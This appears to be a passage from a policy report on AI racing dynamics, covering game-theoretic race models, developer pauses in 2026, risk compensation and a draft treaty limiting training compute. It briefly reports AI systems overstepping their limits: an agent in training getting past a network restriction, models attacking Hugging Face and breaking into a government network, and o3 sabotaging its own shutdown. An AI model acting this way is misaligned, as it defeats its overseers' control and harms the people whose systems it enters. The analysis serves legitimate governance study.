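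Sabotage could cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent. In a discussion of AI and nuclear forces, the Modern War Institute warns that false data and other tampering might damage the safeguards that keep an advanced system in line with its operators' aims. It suggests that nuclear powers might therefore come to treat some kinds of interference as off limits. A physical attack avoids that problem but has to happen before the system has spread.

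Countries outside the contest would have little influence over any of this. A country that mainly buys AI could lose access to it if a data centre abroad were attacked. If a country hosts data centres for a foreign developer, the developer's enemies might treat them as targets.

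## How does racing change what national measures achieve?

Rivalry over AI also changes what a government can achieve at home, because developers and states are under pressure to cut precautions when a rival may get ahead. A government that slows its own developers must worry that foreign ones will carry on, and its own developers will point this out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials determined not to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

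Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Researchers use each generation of AI systems to learn how to make the next one safe. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, if a race doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation before the next arrives. They therefore know less at every level of capability than they would have at a slower pace.

### A model of the race

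*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

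A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that taking more risks rarely changes who wins.

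Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

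*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. At that level, a team gains nothing by cutting its safety further. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the extra danger reduces that payoff by 0.01 × 0.5, also 0.005. Both teams would be better off with complete safety, because each would still win half the time and there would be no disasters.

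The result changes if teams know more. If a team knows only its own capability, *c*, it takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, and its safety level is *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits the precautions it can take. Its safety level is that lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. The table applies these formulas with *μ* = 1.

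| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and greater enmity both increase the chance of disaster, with one exception. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, extra teams can lower that chance, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

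A country that spies on foreign laboratories may get useful warning of an accident, but it may also learn that a rival is close behind and tell its own developers to hurry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it raises a similar worry. If countries knew exactly what capability superintelligence required, the leading country might be confident enough of winning to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of victory.

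### When one country acts alone

Suppose that, in the model, a domestic safety law obliges one of the two teams that each chose *s* = 0.5 to take complete precautions. If the other team knows this, it can win without cutting so many corners, so its best choice of *s* rises to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

The law raises even the regulated team's chance of building a successful AI, from 25% to 33%. But it raises the rival's chance from 25% to 54%, so a government that cared mainly about staying ahead would see the law as a defeat. The law's effect also depends on how the rival responds. If the rival did not believe in it and stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would still be 44% and the regulated team would succeed only one time in eight.

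With five teams, a law that binds one of them achieves much less. The other four go on racing each other, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to about 75%. This matters because the best openly released models are only months behind the leaders, so the real race has many participants. In a model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more firms enter.

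A government could respond by merging its leading developers into one project, and it wouldn't need foreign consent to do so. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But a national merger would leave the foreign teams in the race and put a great deal of power in one organisation.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the effect of racing in months. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computers between customers, capability research and safety research. An accident at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake, so each bears only part of the danger it creates. This gives each developer a reason to go too fast, and wanting to win gives it another.

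In Gan's main case, the racing developers get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule limiting how much computing goes into capability research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one developer followed the rule, the others would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

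These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also reports results for a 25% risk. His method of fitting the model does not work if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Even the direction of the result depends on the assumption that an extra month of delay reduces the danger, and reduces it more the harder developers are racing. This assumption holds in Gan's main case but not in every version of the model. For example, if developers learned nothing from safety research, going slower would only keep dangerous systems in use for longer.

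### The game between Washington and Beijing

States face similar incentives. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026), a paper for RAND, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Root's version, mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries sabotage each other.

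Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors. Root is more optimistic when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These risks could give the countries a reason to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI.

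Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND study, show where the change happens. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and if either accelerated, both pay a cost *c* for the danger. (This *c* has nothing to do with capability in the earlier model.) If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating alone brings an advantage of

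(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the advantage is worth more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is worth less than *c*, the game is a coordination game with two equilibria: both accelerate, or both keep to the baseline. The table uses invented values, with *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, so the advantage is worth 1.2.

| Cost of the danger (*c*) | Both keep to baseline | Accelerate alone | Keep to baseline alone | Both accelerate |
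|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5 |

In the first row, a country that expects its rival to hold back can gain by accelerating (7.2 against 7), but in the second row it would lose. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons. Building them was a prisoner's dilemma, but using them is a stag hunt, another name for this kind of coordination game, because neither side wants to strike if the other won't.

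In both rows, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. Unilateral restraint looks worse here than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to expose both to the full danger. Slowing down alone therefore forfeits the prize without making anyone safer. They acknowledge that the danger may be greater when both accelerate, in which case a domestic limit has some value even if the rival ignores it.

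### Which national measures survive a race?

Some national measures, such as licensing and mandatory pauses, slow a country's own AI developers, who can cite every month of delay as an argument against the measures. Others, such as hardening infrastructure and keeping backup supplies, don't slow developers. For example, a water company can install manual valves without delaying work at any AI laboratory.

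| Measure | Slows domestic developers? | Effect on the source of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before training or release | Yes | Lowers the risk from domestic projects |
| Mandatory pause | Yes | Delays the risk, and gives safety research more time |
| Incident reporting | Slightly | Little, unless somebody acts on the reports |
| Last-resort shutdown power | Only when officials use it | Stops a known domestic danger |
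| Hardening of infrastructure | No | None directly |
| Stocks of food, medicine and fuel | No | None directly |

The measures in the last two rows would still work even in an intense race, which is a strong practical reason to begin with them. But developers could keep increasing the danger while utilities were rebuilding.

A pause may also delay developers by less than its own length. In Gan's model, computing capacity doubles every six months, even while a developer waits. Halving the share of computers used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the 18-month period only to about 22 months. By the same equations, a six-month pause at the start would delay the end of the period by only 2.4 months, because the developer would resume with twice the computing capacity. The same pause a year into the period would delay the end by about 4.4 months.

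Safety researchers could still use all six months of an early pause. But a government that wanted a six-month delay would also have to stop the build-up of chips or make the pause longer. Either would give its developers more reason to object.

### What developers did in 2026

Racing does not make restraint impossible, since two leading developers paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

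OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company said the pause would cover all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

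The pauses delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money while its rivals were releasing new models, and no law required them. They are good evidence that a developer will hold back when its own systems alarm it, but they were short, and each company decided for itself when the danger had passed. Shelving one model also did not end that line of models, which includes GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network.

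Anthropic had already shown how competition limits such restraint. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models improve. The old policy included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

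Anthropic's change resembles the behaviour of the leading team when everyone's capability is public, since that team's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses while level with its rivals may let them take the lead. But other developers are under the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close, so the promise to pause lapses when people would most want somebody to keep it.

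The journalists Sanger and Volz report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to only one of Amodei's three proposals, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two concerned the pace of progress across the industry and cooperation between countries, and Anthropic wanted others to join it before it slowed down.

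By contrast, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example gives some support to voluntary restraint. But his position also shows that a leading developer may decline to join a common slowdown, leaving the others to decide whether to slow down without it.

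The American government was even less willing. When a reporter asked Donald Trump about the risk of human extinction, he said he had no such concerns but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". He said the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, whoever is comfortably ahead can be more careful, but Trump treated his country's lead as something to protect by moving fast.

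This attitude also affects officials who might want stricter rules. Michael Garcia, who left the American cybersecurity agency CISA in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that these calls can change or stop it. The administration's main measure that summer was a voluntary 30-day safety review of new models, which exempted open-source models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, added safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model the race continues as fast as before.

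Events in 2026 fit the division between the two groups of measures fairly well. Developers and governments accepted audits, reviews and short pauses after accidents, but resisted anything that would hold them back for a long time while a rival kept going.

### Would better protection make developers bolder?

Even hardening may change the race, because people may take more risks when they feel better protected. This is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. If developers and governments reacted to hardened infrastructure in the same way, some of its benefit would disappear.

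A small change to the model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose hardening makes a disaster less damaging, so that teams lose only a share *d* of what they would have lost before. Cutting corners now costs them less, and the equilibrium safety level becomes

*s* = *d* × *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

The table shows the effect of hardening that reduces a disaster's severity by a fifth (*d* = 0.8), with enmity at 0.5. Expected damage is the chance of disaster times its severity, which is set at 100 without hardening.

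| Race | Chance of disaster before | Chance after | Expected damage before | Expected damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, *μ* = 0.5 | 80% | 84% | 80 | 67 |
| Two teams, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 50 | 48 |
| Two teams, *μ* = 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 20 | 29 |

Hardening works well in the reckless race of five teams because they have few precautions left to drop. It does more harm than good in the most careful race, where teams have more precautions to drop.

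Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reports the same pattern in a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, developers trade safety against performance. When a breakthrough makes AI safer at any given performance, they can push performance further to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain. But developers already at the limit of what is technically possible cannot push performance further, so for them every improvement in safety reduces risk.

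Competition makes risk compensation worse but isn't necessary for it. The blog post *Notes on risk compensation* considers one developer with no rivals. Other people supply an amount *S* of safety work, and the developer chooses a capability level *C*. In the post's basic example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The developer values survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without the new AI is than a catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*.

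Let *k* = 1 and *S* = 2. The developer chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If others double the safety work to *S* = 4, the developer chooses *C* = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. If a rule had held capability at 1, doubling the safety work would have raised the chance of survival to 78%. In this example, safety work is much more effective with a limit on capability than without one.

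The example is deliberately extreme because it assumes the developer never stops gaining from extra capability. The post compares this with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, few people would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Early improvements increased the number of accidents by making flight worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, since passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

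All of these models assume that a developer would otherwise have held back because of the risk. The pauses of 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic did so at least some of the time, so they had some restraint to lose. However, they were reacting to their own agents' behaviour, and a new manual valve at a power station would probably not have made them resume any sooner. A government is more likely to notice such a valve, and might use a hardened grid as an argument against a pause.

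### What experiments show

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of this on 338 people, who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

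The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about risk compensation, because people who hardly react when a danger grows may not react much when it shrinks. The state of the race did predict unsafe choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to push them towards it.

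The second finding is tentative. The researchers looked for it only after their main predictions had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control would harm everybody.

Climate policy offers an analogy with more evidence. Some people fear that the public will stop supporting emissions cuts if it hears about adaptation, such as sea walls, or geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found no general loss of support in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave German participants a chance to spend money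 on carbon offsets and report that those who had learned about the particles did not spend less.

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), however, found that learning about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air could indirectly weaken support for cutting emissions, because it made climate change seem less threatening. In a group game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), citizens kept contributing to prevention even when a policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected citizens to contribute less, so they tended not to use it, although everyone would have done better if they had.

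These experiments count against the idea that protection always makes people careless, and the last one is a reason not to withhold useful protection for fear that it will. They are much weaker evidence about AI developers, because a developer that drops a precaution may beat its rivals, an advantage that a citizen doesn't get from buying fewer carbon offsets.

### Could protection calm the race?

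Resilience might instead reduce the pressure to race, because a country that can survive a rival's success has less reason to rush. Mazarr's case for reassurance depends on this. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, which gives the idea a little support.

In the adjusted race formula, hardening that makes a disaster a fifth less damaging reduces *d* to 0.8, which lowers the safety level. If the hardening also reduces the fear of a rival's success by a fifth, *e* falls by the same proportion and the safety level returns to where it started, so the country gets the full benefit of its hardening. If that fear falls by more than a fifth, the teams become more careful than they were before.

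The result is similar in the game between two countries. If they are holding back in the second row of the table, where the danger reduces payoffs by 2, and hardening halves that reduction, they move to the first row and each has a reason to accelerate. If both do, they get 6 each instead of 7. But if resilience also raises the value of coming second from 4 to 7, accelerating alone is worth 8.1 and mutual restraint is worth 8.5, so restraint is stable again. If the countries had been racing from the start, halving the reduction would have raised their payoffs from 5 to 6.

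Reassurance therefore has to reduce the fear of losing the race, and ordinary protection against accidents may not do that. Better defences against cyberattack might do both, because they would work against a rival's AI as well as an uncontrolled one. Fuel reserves for hospitals would make an AI accident less damaging but would do little about a rival's economic or military dominance.

Relations between the two countries also matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Resilience measures could help keep hostility moderate if both sides saw them as defensive. A rival could easily see food stocks and manual valves that way, because they threaten nobody. But if it saw a country building the hidden and duplicated data centres in Mazarr's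 plan, it could reasonably suspect that the country meant to win the race.

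## What would international limits add, and can they be obtained?

Monitoring, containment and hardening mostly deal with a dangerous AI system after somebody has built it. A domestic licence or pause acts earlier, but only on projects in one country. Supporters of an international limit argue that only such a limit would reduce how often dangerous systems appear worldwide.

A powerful state can slow some foreign projects by withholding chips, but it would gain little time by stopping its own development alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped developing frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a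 couple of years. Nobody knows how far beyond the present frontier the danger lies, so it could take longer for other developers to reach it.

Scher and colleagues also give two reasons for not relying on resilience. Even if defenders could eventually protect all critical infrastructure, AI systems might be able to attack it first. Superintelligence might also create new kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for. They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. The first reason is well supported, because AI systems improve at cyberattacks within months and utilities take years to upgrade. The second is a judgement about machines that don't exist, and readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to share it.

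### A treaty drafted in advance

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fear that uncontrolled superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

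| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

The ban starts below the present frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted training compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

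Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would have to work on site at first, because secure monitoring built into the chips may take another two to five years to develop. They would also track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and only two or three companies dominate the specialised memory.

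Limiting computation is not enough, because better methods have cut the operations needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

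Enforcement would begin with sanctions. If they failed, a member could take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage proposal discussed earlier, but inspectors would provide better evidence than spies alone. However, the agreement could not guarantee that a nuclear power would keep its promise after another state bombed its data centres.

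A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this arrangement, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### What the industry has asked for

AI companies' staff have asked for something much looser. In July 2026, 1,134 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

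In an open letter, frontier lab employees ask governments to prepare for a slowdown but don't ask anyone to slow down now, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The caution is understandable, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can risk going first.

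In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for cooperation between countries as well as within the industry. His June essay had described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls against autocracies, according to The Decoder. A pace agreed only among democracies would slow American developers while Chinese developers continued at full speed with fewer chips, so the September proposal is more relevant to a worldwide risk.

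AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may create AI above a specified capability level. Developers could not get round such a limit by training more efficiently, as they could with a cap on computation. But a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, when any dangerous system already exists. A capability rule would therefore have to require developers to raise capability in small steps and test after each one, with the limit set well below the level that governments feared.

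The pacing proposals are useful evidence of what the industry might accept, but they contain little detail about who would inspect whom or what would happen to a state that cheated. The draft treaty gives a clearer idea of what an enforceable limit would involve.

### What could a hidden project achieve?

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table scales their figures to larger hidden clusters and adds their view of how easily governments could find each one.

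| Hidden H100s | Can governments find them? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A state that hid 1,000 chips could break the ban in 12 days, and inspectors might never know. But the ban has a wide safety margin. The same project would have to stay hidden for more than three years to exceed the ban's limit a hundredfold, and any of its staff could report it in that time.

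More efficient training would erode this margin. If efficiency tripled each year, a project that started two years later could get the same result from those 1,000 chips in about four months. Within three years, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. The treaty therefore depends on its research restrictions, which are also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

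Imperfect restrictions would still help a great deal. Suppose they cut the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to 1.3-fold, a figure invented for illustration. Over a decade, the computation needed for a given capability would then fall by a factor of 14 instead of 59,000.

A treaty could do less about models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep it. The draft limits further training of these models but lets people keep running them. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable in August 2025 because models at the time did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research substantially. They warn that a treaty agreed after models gained that ability would have to control how people used them, which would require more invasive monitoring.

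That warning matters more after the summer of 2026. A halt agreed now would leave in place the models that attacked Hugging Face and broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. It would prevent more capable successors, but each year of delay raises the capability level at which a halt could begin.

### Would China cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes any such treaty. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that China favours controls on AI because it "intends to cheat", knowing that American courts and officials would hold American companies to the rules. They also argue that China is behind in several areas, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

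Their historical examples are Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which they say had a very poor record on arms control. They want the United States to deny chips, software and expertise to China and its partners, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

They also argue that inspectors could not verify an AI treaty, because the same model can draft both a legal document and a fraudulent email, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. They acknowledge in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument. The section therefore carries little weight as expert testimony, though the argument still deserves an answer.

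That objection is a good one against a treaty on how people use AI, but for a cap on training, an inspector only has to establish how much computation went into the model. Scher and colleagues add that training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Slow cables could therefore let a data centre serve customers but not train a large model.

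Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also relies on controlling chips. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If smugglers can evade a treaty's chip register, they can evade export controls too. A treaty would at least allow inspectors into Chinese data centres, which export controls do not.

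The history of arms control shows that hostile states can accept intrusive inspections for years, but that one of them may still cheat eventually. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to 13 years of inspections at former missile factories. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

Dodge and Hochberg worry that China would gain power over the United States by cheating on international limits. But a secret Chinese project that lost control of its system would endanger China too, so Beijing would have its own reason for restraint if it believed the danger was real. They take some of this danger seriously, and describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown. But the speed they recommend would give researchers less time to understand such behaviour.

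The draft treaty has a serious weakness of its own. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of every member of its Executive Council, which would initially be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its spies, or on the suspicion that a veto would arouse.

Stronger inspections would be harder to negotiate. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. The draft provides for such access in medium-sized training runs, including to the code, the data and, on request, the model. Wilkinson and colleagues also see no incentive for the United States to accept by treaty what it could do through domestic law.

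A more modest treaty might monitor only a data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic. This would expose fewer secrets, but Scher and colleagues think these measurements alone would provide only clues. Such monitoring could also miss a forbidden improvement in AI methods.

### Non-members, delay and the power of two governments

The invented comparison at the start assumed that a limit would cut serious losses of control by 80%. Suppose the 0.10 cases a year come from ten projects, each with a 1% annual chance of causing one. A treaty stops eight of them, but one continues in a country that refuses to join, and a member hides the other. If those two are no more dangerous than before, the rate falls to 0.02 cases a year, the assumed 80% cut.

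But projects outside the treaty might take fewer precautions, since they would face no inspections and would have a chance to get ahead. If each has a 3% chance of losing control in a year, the rate falls only to 0.06 cases a year. Ordinary defences that stop half of the recoverable cases would leave 0.036 cases a year, and strong national defences could match that without a treaty. The limit keeps its large advantage only if members can also restrain projects outside the treaty.

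The draft tries to do this by letting member countries buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while normally banning exports to non-members. This would be a strong incentive for a country that imports its chips but a much weaker one for a country that could make its own, which is another reason China would have to be a founding member.

Negotiations could also take too long. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks. If training became three times as efficient every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, and the original threshold would be useless. The draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which both Council members would have to agree. That could keep a treaty up to date once it was in force, but it wouldn't shorten the first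 negotiation.

This flexibility concentrates power, because the United States and China could amend the treaty for every member without anyone else's consent. The Council could later admit other states. Governments would also supervise large data centres and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse these arrangements, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control superintelligence.

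Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If AI develops as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the world might accept decades of surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent. Review dates and independent courts would reduce this risk. The draft requires a review conference every three years, but the Council would convene it and decide what to change.

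### Why a treaty would still need an emergency plan

In the invented comparison, national defences still had to stop some serious cases even when the international limit succeeded. These could come from existing models, training runs the treaty allowed, or projects inspectors had missed. Scher and colleagues therefore include incident response among the measures governments should start now, and joint protection of infrastructure among the later stages of their plan.

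The treaty would also rely on national powers. Its technical body could order a pause if a permitted training run showed worrying behaviour, but the host government would have to make the company obey. A country without a last-resort shutdown power might be unable to enforce the pause in time.

The treaty would also make emergency response easier. Members would update their registers of large clusters every 90 days with the type, number and location of the chips. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had no list of what to disconnect. A register would show officials where an AI system could get the most computing power, though it would not reveal copies of the system on ordinary computers.

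### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have begun to talk about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one refers to AI. A future treaty would have to define such terms carefully, because a ban on superintelligence in the American sense would apply to all AI, including chatbots.

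*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. Almost two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. OpenAI's slow warning to Australia shows why staffing matters.

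In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Their next meeting was due in Shenzhen the following week. The Shenzhen understanding concerns military decisions, on which the two countries already had a 2024 agreement restricting AI control of nuclear weapons.

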